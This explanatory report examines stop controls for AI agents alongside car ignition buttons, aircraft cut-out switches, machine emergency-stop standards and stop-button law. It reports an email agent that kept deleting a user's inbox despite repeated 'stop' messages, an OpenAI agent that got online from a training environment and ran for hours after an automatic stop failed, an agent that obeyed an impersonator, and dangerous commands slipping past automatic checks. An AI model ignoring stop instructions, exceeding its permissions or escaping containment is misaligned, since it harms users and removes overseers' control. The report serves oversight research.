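The two sources differ on how often Claude Code stops to ask the user something. Anthropic found that it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but in Baumann and colleagues' data it asked in only about 3 percent of turns. The frequency matters because a question may be the only thing that gets users who have stopped watching to look again.

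### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt lets users stop an action before it begins, but only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. It reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

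A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent of commands if only one in a hundred deserved a refusal. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

A planted dangerous command is a better test because everyone should refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

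The testers had no files of their own at risk, so people at their own computers would probably refuse more often. The drop from 17 to 5 percent fits approval fatigue, but the testers who answered more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Paying attention to approval prompts doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision (some reports involved both problems). For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

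People who check one thing carefully may neglect another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent did this, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning people may therefore not be enough to make them read the prompts.

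### Replacing prompts with automatic checks

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

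Anthropic compares auto mode with what people actually do, not with careful review. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission prompts bypassed. In the experiment with the testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. These included 800 that a person had approved. People caught only 6 that the check missed, so keeping the prompts alongside it would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 percent.

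Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without waiting. But Willison, an independent commentator, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got past the check. In its earlier post, Anthropic called automatic checking "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

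A prompt is useful for more than catching dangerous commands, but the experiment did not measure its other benefits. Because the prompt pauses the agent and shows the user its next action, she may notice that the agent is working on the wrong report, even if the command is harmless. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a poor approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent said they intervened over a risky or destructive command, the kind of problem auto mode is designed to catch.

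People who turn off prompts may interrupt more often but still intervene less overall. Suppose a user gets three prompts per turn and refuses 3 percent of them. She refuses at least one prompt in about 9 percent of turns. If she also interrupts 5 percent of turns, she steps in during up to 14 percent. If she then turns the prompts off and interrupts 9 percent of turns, as Anthropic's experienced users do, she may step in less often than before. The three prompts per turn are a guess, and the calculation assumes that Anthropic doesn't already count refusals as interruptions.

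A better design would keep only a few prompts, for decisions that users can judge, such as whether to accept a plan. In the same survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Software isn't yet good at predicting the other moments when a user would want to step in. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this at each step of a web task. The best model was right 85.3 percent of the time, the same as if it had always predicted that the user would do nothing. It did identify some of the moments when users wanted to step in, but an agent that relied on such a model to decide when to ask would often fail to ask at those moments.

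### What usage records cannot show

Records of interruptions don't show which interruptions were false stops or which uninterrupted turns were missed stops. To find out, someone has to establish what the agent did wrong, or what it would have done if the user had let it continue.

A company that looks only at interruptions in its usage records can easily overlook problems that users miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers could detect missed faults because they had planted them. Participants left the hidden fault unresolved in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they were highly confident in the result.

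People with more experience of AI agents did not catch more of the hidden faults. This weakens the suggestion that experienced users have learned when to step in. Programming skill seemed to matter more. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the faults and advanced programmers 57 percent, although these groups had only six and seven people.

Most of this evidence comes from people writing software. Anthropic's study of expertise, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, has more evidence on other users. Claude inferred people's occupations from the transcripts. Counting only successes with firm evidence, such as passing tests, people in software jobs succeeded in about 30 percent of sessions and everyone else in about 26 percent. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Novices succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, and users with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 percent. An accountant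 who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows exactly what the script should do with her accounts.

Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else's. Giving up may be sensible when an agent is making no progress, but the user may leave it running.

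Anthropic did not measure interruptions in this study. The results also can't fairly show whether novices correct the agent less often, because Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent. Users who rarely did so were therefore more likely to be rated as novices.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so more people who don't write code will use it. The safety data Anthropic published in August came only from Claude Code, so they don't show whether an office worker would refuse to let an agent share a confidential folder outside the company, or whether the automatic check would block it.

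## Incident reports: a runaway car, an airliner and an email agent

Usage records show how often people stop a machine, but rarely why an attempt to stop one failed. Accident investigators can sometimes find out. On 28 August 2009, a borrowed Lexus ES 350 sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing the driver, Mark Saylor, and three members of his family. A floor mat of the wrong type had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal.

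The car had a start button instead of an ignition key. Pressing the button stopped the engine at once if the car was parked, but the driver had to hold it down for up to three seconds if the car was moving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road safety in the United States. Its investigator listed the button among the significant factors in the crash and noted that the dashboard had no instruction to hold it down, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011).

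Saylor had served 19 years in the California Highway Patrol, but driving experience doesn't teach someone how long to hold a button in an unfamiliar car. IEEE Spectrum's *More On Runaway Luxury Cars* reports that the ES 350's manual apparently didn't include the instruction until the 2009 model. Someone who borrows a car is unlikely to read the manual anyway.

Nobody in the car survived to say whether Saylor tried the button. An earlier crash is better evidence that having to hold the button kept drivers from shutting off the car. In July 2007, a Toyota Camry accelerated against its driver's wishes and hit a Honda Accord, killing the Honda's driver. The Camry's driver told investigators that he had pressed the power button several times, not knowing that he had to hold it.

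Engineers from NASA, who helped NHTSA investigate Toyota's runaway cars, thought most people would press the start-stop button briefly. In an emergency, people fall back on the action they have practised most, and a brief press had always worked before. Someone who parks twice a day makes more than 700 brief presses a year and perhaps never a long one. The engineers wrote that in a moving car the brief press fails "no matter how many times the driver executes it in rapid succession".

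### Why the driver had to hold the button

Toyota required a three-second hold because a driver reaching for something else might bump the button, and stopping the engine removes the power assistance for the steering and brakes. A Toyota spokesperson called the hold a safety feature in itself, according to a USA Today story that IEEE Spectrum quotes.

A guard over an emergency stop involves the same trade-off, but people can see a guard, whereas nothing about a flat button suggests that it needs a long press. A driver who knows about the hold loses about three seconds, in which a car travelling at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 133 metres. A driver who doesn't know about it may never stop the engine.

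The brakes were a poor substitute. They use a vacuum from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot, and an engine running at full throttle can't replenish it. NHTSA found that an ES 350 in this state needed more than 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) to stop, compared with less than 200 feet normally. Pumping the pedal, as a frightened driver may well do, uses up the remaining vacuum. One driver who complained to NHTSA had stood on the brake with both feet while the front wheels spun. The driver also tried the ignition button and the gear lever, but neither worked.

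Other carmakers' buttons worked differently. Some needed a tap and others a longer press. In some moving cars, pressing the button shifted the transmission to neutral and left the engine running, which removes power from the wheels but keeps the power steering. In others, the driver could not switch off the engine while the car was moving.

Most of these designs have some merit individually. But because they differed, what a driver learned in one car could be wrong in the next, much as Esc stops one coding agent and not another. The problem was also growing quickly, as carmakers went from producing about 5,000 vehicles with keyless ignition for the 2002 model year to more than 1.2 million for 2008.

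In 2009, an NHTSA spokesperson told USA Today that drivers needed to familiarise themselves with this new technology. Two years later, NHTSA proposed requiring carmakers to adapt instead.

### The half-second rule

Under the 2011 proposal, holding the button for half a second would stop the engine, whether the car was moving or parked. The engine would have to be off within one second of the start of the press. Only the driver could then restart it. Otherwise, a fuel-saving system that switches the engine off and on in traffic might restart an engine the driver had just stopped in an emergency.

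NHTSA expected half a second to be long enough to prevent most accidental shutdowns and short enough for drivers to tolerate every day. The idea is attractive because drivers would practise the emergency stop each time they parked, even if they didn't know it existed.

The proposal would have prohibited cars that shift to neutral instead of shutting down. NHTSA reasoned that a driver who presses "off" expects the engine to stop, and may do something rash if it keeps running. An engine that races after the driver presses the button does make the button seem broken, but the neutral design keeps the power assistance that a shutdown removes. NHTSA had no data on which danger was greater. It asked for comments and drafted wording that would allow the neutral design if the comments persuaded it.

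NHTSA took the half second from a January 2011 recommended practice by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which allowed half a second to two seconds in a moving car. The SAE also wanted two or three presses in a row to stop the engine. NHTSA left this out because it thought drivers who were used to the half-second press would have no reason to press repeatedly.

That was probably too optimistic. NHTSA would still have let carmakers accept a tap as short as 60 milliseconds for starting the engine, to avoid annoying customers. Drivers would then have practised both tapping and holding the same button, and a frightened driver might easily tap it. If several quick presses had also stopped the engine, drivers who made this mistake could still have shut it off by tapping repeatedly. This would have caused few accidental shutdowns, since people seldom bump a button three times in a row.

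NHTSA also considered requiring a separate kill switch in plain view, in an eye-catching colour such as red. Ideally, drivers would use it every time they switched off the car, so that they learned what it did. Motorcycles already had to have an engine stop control on the right handlebar. NHTSA decided against requiring a separate switch in cars because the extra hardware would cost money and take time to introduce, and because it couldn't tell whether drivers would find the switch easier to use in an emergency than a button they had to hold for half a second.

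A red switch would have helped people in borrowed and hired cars because they could have recognised it before anything went wrong, whereas a button that must be held for half a second looks exactly like one that must be held for three. But carmakers would have had to agree on where to put the switch, or drivers would have needed to search for it at speed.

### What the critics said and what became of the rule

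In a 2011 letter to NHTSA, *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking; Anti-Theft and Rollaway Standard*, the Massachusetts firm Safety Research & Strategies agreed that all cars should shut down in the same way. But it objected that NHTSA had "produced no human factors-testing", meaning tests of how people actually use machines, to justify half a second.

The charge is largely fair, because NHTSA offered no test in which startled drivers tried to stop a car by holding a button for half a second. Experts had considered the number, however. The SAE committee included human factors experts, and some of them knew of carmakers' private studies, but they did not share the data with one another. NHTSA also had government specialists review the SAE's document.

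The firm made a similar complaint about the proposal's warning sounds. Keyless cars had created another problem because drivers could walk away without realising that the engine was on. A driver with a metal key can feel that it has turned and can take it out. The owner of a Lexus LS460 left the fob in the car, closed the garage and went to bed with the engine running. A carbon monoxide alarm woke the owner at about 2:15 am. NHTSA proposed a one-second alert outside the car for drivers who left with the fob while the engine was on, but it would not have sounded in this case because the fob stayed in the car.

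NHTSA took the 85-decibel volume of its alerts from a standard for vehicle lifts. Safety Research & Strategies pointed out that the testing behind that standard had measured background noise at six places in a city. Nobody had checked whether the alert would change what drivers did.

NHTSA appears never to have finalized the half-second rule. Its second notice titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* extended the comment period after a petition from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers. A related 2012 proposal would have made the brake pedal override a stuck accelerator. That would have suited a panicking driver better than any button, because she will press the brake first. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* withdrew the 2012 proposal in 2019.

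### A cut-out switch among many alarms

Even trained professionals can struggle to use a kill switch in an emergency. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could stop this with two cut-out switches in the cockpit, and the procedure was already familiar from earlier 737s. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering only the nose-down movement. In the real failures, the faulty sensor also caused the control column to shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out which alarms mattered while struggling to hold the nose up.

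The cut-out switches could work. The day before the first crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The crew that crashed did not use them. In the second accident the pilots did, but then had trouble moving the tail surface by hand and apparently switched the power back on. The Safety Board wanted manufacturers to assess how pilots react to all the alerts that a failure would produce. By that standard, Boeing had tested how well pilots used the switches after the hardest part, working out what was wrong, had been done for them.

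### An inbox that the agent was only supposed to review

Summer Yue had told her email agent, OpenClaw, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." In the posts that Willison reproduced, she wrote that this approach had been working well on a "toy" inbox.

Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation grows too long, the program replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

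Her screenshot shows the agent preparing what it called a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She answered from her phone:

| Time | Her message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | A question about what was going on, and a request to describe it |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

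The agent continued to run commands and wrote a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue then ran to her Mac mini, the computer the agent was running on.

Her first message was a question, so she may still have been deciding whether anything was wrong. The next three were in-band stops, and sending them took time she could have spent running. Two to four minutes passed between the first message and the last. The imaginary agent from the earlier example, which deletes two emails a second, would have deleted 240 to 480 in that time. The real agent's speed is unknown, and the posts don't include how many emails she lost or recovered.

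The screenshot is good evidence that Yue asked the agent to stop and that it carried on. The explanation that compaction removed her instruction rests on her word. She is well placed to recognise compaction, but she doesn't say how she established this. If she asked the agent, its answer is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason without any record of what happened. A copy of the summary that the program made would be much more convincing. She was right if her instruction was missing from it, but if it was there, the model had read the instruction and disregarded it, which is a different fault.

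It is also unclear why the stop messages failed. OpenClaw holds a new message until the running tools have finished, which could explain a delay but not why the agent then started new commands. Either the messages were held until the whole task ended, or the model read at least one of them and continued.

Either way, Yue had reason to trust the agent because it had behaved well on a small inbox, but that test could not have revealed the fault. A small inbox doesn't fill the model's memory, so it never triggers compaction. No number of successful runs there could show how the agent would behave in a conversation long enough to need a summary.

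Her instruction was also the only thing protecting the emails. If the agent had been allowed to read and label messages but not delete them, it could not have emptied the inbox even if it had lost her instruction entirely. The agent would have been less useful, since she would have had to do the deleting herself, but that would have been a small inconvenience for an inbox she cared about.

### OpenAI's two and a half hours

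OpenAI had far better resources than a person with a phone, but took much longer to stop one of its agents. On 20 September 2026, the agent got online from a training environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports the timeline that the company later published.

| Event | Time since the agent first got through |
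|---|---|
| A monitoring system raised an alert | About 12 minutes |
| A staff member acknowledged the alert | About 15 minutes |
| The training run should have stopped automatically | It did not |
| Staff stopped the run by hand | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

About nine tenths of the agent's time online came after a person had acknowledged the alert. If the run had stopped then, the agent would have been online for about a quarter of an hour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) likewise describes a run that was supposed to shut down automatically but continued until a person ended it.

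A month earlier, OpenAI had announced steps to improve the security and monitoring of these environments (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The monitoring worked reasonably well on 20 September, at least compared with the stop, but an alert helps only if something then ends the action.

An automatic stop may even slow people down if they rely on it. Someone who acknowledges an alert and believes the system is already shutting down has no reason to do anything else, and colleagues who see the acknowledgement may assume she is dealing with it. It is a guess that this happened at OpenAI, but it could explain why a team of experts took more than two hours over something they could do by hand.

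OpenAI later announced a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, which doesn't include the time staff take to decide. The new system would have ended the incident in under 16 minutes if staff had decided to stop the agent as soon as they acknowledged the alert, but it would have saved very little time if they had needed two hours to realise that the automatic stop had failed.

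Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself breaks down, which may matter more than its speed. Like a boat driver's lanyard, it lets the machine run only while the connection holds. A stop that depends on a signal getting through can fail and leave the agent running, as happened in September. But the new design doesn't help if the system is working and no person or software tells it to stop the job.

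OpenAI controlled the computers, the network and the agent's access, and it had someone available to acknowledge an alert within three minutes. Few users of agents have any of these. Yue's one advantage was that her agent was on a single computer close enough to run to. A user whose agent runs in the cloud can't do that and depends on whatever stop control the company provides.

### Where each attempt to stop broke down

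A successful stop takes six steps, and these attempts failed at different ones. The table uses the Camry driver instead of Saylor because the Camry driver could describe what he did.

| Step | Camry driver, 2007 | First 737 MAX crew, 2018 | Yue, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the trouble | Yes | Yes, among many alerts | Yes | Yes, after 12 minutes |
| Decide to stop it | Yes | Did not turn to the cut-out | Yes | Yes, at an unknown time |
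| Find the control | Yes | Within reach | Chat first, then the computer | Yes |
| Operate it | Pressed too briefly | No | Yes | By hand, after 2.5 hours |
| Control takes effect | No | Not tried | Not from the phone | The manual stop did, the automatic one did not |
| See whether it has | Yes | Not tried | Yes | Unclear |

All of them noticed that something was wrong, but that doesn't mean noticing is easy. A car at full throttle is impossible to overlook, and a fault that nobody notices seldom leads to an incident report.

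The Camry driver and Yue made nearly the same mistake, if it was one. Each used the method that normally controlled the machine. The driver pressed the button briefly, as one would to turn off a parked car, and Yue typed a message, as one would to give an agent any other instruction. Neither method worked in the emergency, and neither user got a useful hint about what to do instead. Both tried the same method again, with Yue typing in capitals.

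It would be better to make the everyday method work in an emergency, as NHTSA tried to do with the half-second press. For an agent, a program could check each incoming message before the model reads it and halt the agent immediately if the message is a plain "stop". Matching only messages that contain nothing but a stop phrase would avoid most false stops, such as halting on "Stop sending me newsletters", which asks the agent to do something. It would also miss some of the phrases people use when they panic. For example, a user might type "Do not do that" in a panic or as an ordinary correction. A false stop would do little harm here, so the program should probably halt on that too and ask what she meant.

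The same remedy would have done little for the 737 MAX crew. They had a reliable control within reach but did not identify the problem it was meant to address. A single button labelled "stop" would not have helped either, because an aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state. They needed fewer simultaneous alarms, or a clearer sign of which one came first.

OpenAI's staff had a working stop, but most of the delay came before they used it. Showing them the message "automatic stop failed: the agent is still running" would have addressed that delay more directly than a faster switch. Yue didn't need such a message, because she was watching her agent delete her emails.

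### What a handful of incidents can prove

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. After the Camry crash, designers could no longer argue that every driver in trouble would think to hold the button. Yue's screenshot shows that an agent may not obey a plain instruction to stop.

It is unclear how often such incidents happen. NHTSA's proposal relied mainly on complaints from owners because the agency's usual crash databases couldn't identify the incidents. The agency warned that the complaints were not a random sample, and that for most of them nobody had checked what happened or whether the type of ignition had played a part. Many other drivers might have had the same trouble and never reported it.

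The estimated number of incidents depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate. NHTSA found six complaints about keyless cars that rolled away after the driver had got out. That would mean about 60 incidents if one in ten such drivers complained, and about 6,000 if one in a thousand did. The complaints provide no evidence for one estimate over the other.

Complaints also leave out the occasions when the design worked. A driver who held the button for three seconds and coasted to the side of the road had little reason to write to NHTSA. A driver who brushed against the button on the motorway had even less, because the hold prevented a shutdown and the driver never noticed. The complaints would look much the same whether the three-second hold had caused more deaths than it prevented or fewer. NHTSA acknowledged this gap by asking for data that compared the two risks.

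NHTSA went ahead with the proposal because it expected the remedy to cost little. Most cars would need only new software, and the agency calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented a single serious injury in three years. This is a sound way to act on incident reports. When a fix is nearly free, a regulator doesn't need to know whether a failure happens ten times a year or a thousand. But the fix must also do little harm, and a shorter press might cause accidental shutdowns that injure people. If it caused as many serious injuries as it prevented, the rule would not be worth its small cost.

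The selection is probably stronger for AI agents. Yue's story attracted attention partly because of her job at Meta, and people whose agents stopped at the first request have little reason to post about it. OpenAI wrote its own timeline, and other companies may have had similar delays that they never published. These cases therefore don't show that a typed "stop" usually fails or that companies usually take hours.

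The most informative comparison in these cases is between two crews who flew the same aircraft with the same fault on consecutive days. The first crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely, while the second did not use them and crashed. This shows that the control could work and that the outcome depended on the crew's understanding of the problem. Few people would have heard about the first flight if the second had also landed safely.

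## What standards and laws require, and how to test a stop control

Engineers who write safety standards try to decide, before any accident happens, what a stop control should do. Their standards for factory machines are the most detailed.

### What an emergency stop has to do

The two main international standards are ISO 13850, on the emergency stop, and IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines. *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), a guide in the trade magazine Control Design, explains how engineers apply them. The table compares some AI agents, which these machine standards don't cover, with the guide's advice.

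| Requirement | Factory machine | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Red control on a yellow background | A button, Esc or Ctrl+C, depending on the product |
| Reach | One at every operator's station, with nothing in the way | Sometimes only on a computer in another room |
| Action | A single press or pull | Copilot needs two presses of Esc |
| Latching | Stays engaged until someone resets it by hand | Claude Code may go straight on to a queued message |
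| Restart | Needs a separate command after the reset | A scheduled task may start the agent again |
| Priority | No other function may override it | OpenClaw holds a typed "stop" until running tools finish |

Twisting a stop button free resets it, which makes a restart possible but does not start the machine. This matters on a large machine, where the person at the button may not see a colleague who is still inside. An engineer quoted in Control Design suggests that maintenance staff who work on live equipment carry wireless stops. The owner of an agent could similarly carry a stop control on a phone.

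*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a supplement to protection that doesn't rely on anyone pressing a button, such as guards and sensors. In many AI agents, by contrast, the user's stop is the main protection once the agent has permission to act.

Control Design also recommends pressing the button regularly to check that the machine stops. Engineers must limit these tests because each emergency stop puts stress on the equipment. A software agent has no brakes to wear out, so its owner could practise stopping it every week on a harmless task, and would also learn where the control is.

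### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) describes them for robots.

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the robot may leave its planned path. |
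| 1 | The power stays on until the robot has come to a controlled stop, then goes off. |
| 2 | The robot comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on, while a safety system checks that it doesn't move. |

According to Control Design, an emergency stop should be category 0 or 1, and most are category 1. Cutting the power at once may leave a heavy spinning part coasting for a long time, whereas powered brakes would stop it sooner. A machine with an unstable load has to slow down gradually, because the load can topple if the machine stops too abruptly.

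A user can't tell from the label "emergency stop" which of these will happen. Svarny and colleagues connected a touch-sensitive skin to three robot arms so that a collision would stop them. On one arm, the input labelled "emergency stop" triggered a controlled stop along the planned path. The skin couldn't trigger that arm's immediate power cut, which was reserved for internal faults and exceeded limits. On another arm, the skin could cut the power at once. The third allowed only a controlled stop along the path or a stop with the power left on. Across 2,250 collision measurements, they found that the choice of stop had important effects on the collisions.

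### A robot that falls without power

Categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off, which works only if a machine without power is harmless, at least once it has stopped moving. A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if the power goes off while it is walking. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap".

In a test cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two workstations. If someone pressed the emergency stop or broke a light beam across the open side, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless signal to stop walking and stand still. The robot also stood still if it lost the wireless signal. It could not move again until someone cleared the fault and acknowledged the stop on a screen.

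Safety engineers can quantify the reliability of most of this chain. In a similar Siemens system for ordinary machines, the parts that detect a press and decide to stop have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Two switches then cut the power, and engineers know how often such switches fail. The humanoid instead relies on its balancing software to complete the stop, and that software runs on a computer without a safety rating. No comparable failure rate exists for this step, so Ding and colleagues don't claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level.

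They tentatively say that the robot's stop resembles category 1, but that its classification depends on whether and when the power goes off. If the power stays on, the stop looks more like category 2, which Control Design leaves out of its advice on emergency stops. A robot that lowered itself to the floor and then switched off would fit category 1 much better.

Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing when somebody presses the button. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the chance of a safe stop from a given state x, meaning the robot's posture and movement at that moment:

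V(x) = the probability that a stop beginning in state x ends in a stable stance within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstrained joint

The designer chooses a minimum probability, α, and counts a state as stoppable if V(x) is at least α. If α is 0.99, up to one in a hundred stops from a stoppable state could still go wrong.

Nobody can make a real robot fall thousands of times to measure V(x), so Sun and colleagues recorded a G1's movements, copied individual moments into a simulation and ran the stopping program from each one. Most moments were easy to stop from and provided little information, so they concentrated on the borderline ones. They then trained a neural network to estimate V(x) while the robot works. The network can trigger a stop by itself before the robot reaches a state from which it would probably fall.

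This would reduce the risk of unlucky timing, because the robot would spend less time in states where pressing the button is dangerous. But Sun and colleagues limited the method to a known task in a known environment, and a home offers neither. Ding and colleagues add that the network outputs a probability, which a certifier can't treat as a guarantee. Three of the Siemens engineers worked on both papers, so the papers don't independently confirm the physical problem, though it is clear enough without that confirmation.

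### When the button does not make the robot go limp

A bystander may well expect a stopped robot to go limp, just as a power tool shuts off when someone unplugs it. If a humanoid stays standing with its motors humming, the bystander may think the stop has failed and pull out the battery, which could make the robot fall on someone nearby.

A person whose sleeve is caught in the robot's hand is worse off, because the sleeve stays caught when the robot stands still. Stopping can also require the robot to move first. Sun and colleagues' safe stance has both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body, so pressing the button can make the arms move. That is reasonable for a robot alone at a workstation but could injure someone holding its arm. The robot arm that folded itself up before its power went off had the same drawback.

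People therefore need to know what the button does. A label could read "Stops and stays standing", and a light or a spoken message could confirm that the robot has stopped and is only keeping its balance. A separate control to open the hands would help a trapped person more than any message. Choosing between two controls is harder in a panic, so the control that opens the hands should also stop the robot. Another control could cut the power once the robot has sat down or someone has secured it.

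### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves the system in a safe state. The safe-state requirement resembles a category 1 stop, since it allows the system to finish safely instead of losing power immediately. The Act doesn't define the safe state for each kind of system. For a humanoid robot, it might mean standing still. For an agent halfway through a bank transfer, it might mean cancelling the transfer or completing it.

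The rule applies to organisations. The provider, which develops the system, must build in a way to stop it. The deployer, which uses the system, must make sure that someone oversees it, largely by following the provider's instructions. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, the stop button goes to a bank employee rather than the applicant.

National Law Review, a legal news site, lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Tidying a private inbox is not on the list, so the rule probably would not have given Summer Yue a better stop button even if she had lived in the EU.

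The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover these uses from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that postponed it. According to VdA, a Portuguese law firm, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

### Why stopping is more than oversight

Perez argues that lawmakers should treat stopping separately from human oversight, because oversight is continuous supervision and a stop is the last resort after ordinary safeguards have failed. A stop doesn't have to involve a person, since a machine can halt itself and then call someone. Lawmakers who think only about oversight leave a person to wait for a rare fault and decide quickly when it comes, which is where humans are weakest. That person may then take the blame for a failure they had no real means of preventing.

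The AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems but doesn't specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what records to keep, and when to resume.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm from a public database. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. The missing element was mostly the legal authority to step in for harms such as deepfakes and biased scoring, and mostly a technical means of stopping the system for physical harms and agents. The percentage is rough because it relies on a public database and classification by AI models, but the difference suggests that agents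 need a working control before they need finer rules about who may use it.

Automatic stops can fail too, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, so a person still has to be ready to step in.

Who may stop a machine depends on how dangerous it is to stop. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button. At a California oil refinery, where a sudden shutdown can release the chemicals it is meant to contain, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one.

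Household agents are usually more like the escalator, but they also take instructions remotely. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A sensible rule would let anyone in the room halt an agent, including a child without an account, but let only the owner delete its files, change its permissions or restart it, so that a prankster could do little more than interrupt it.

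### Bills about developers' models

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and cut off users' access. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that brought their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

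The bill doesn't require a stop button for users. It counts interference with "a lawful instruction to shut down" as a serious incident, but doesn't specify who must give the instruction. A company might therefore have to report an agent that sabotaged a user's attempt to shut it down, but wouldn't have to give users a good way to shut it down. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

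Members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused on 11 September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. In October, it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill to help it investigate how AI-related incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government's objection to a national shutdown hardly applies to a user's stop control, because a user who stops her own agent doesn't need to stop anyone else's.

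### Testing with the people who will use the control

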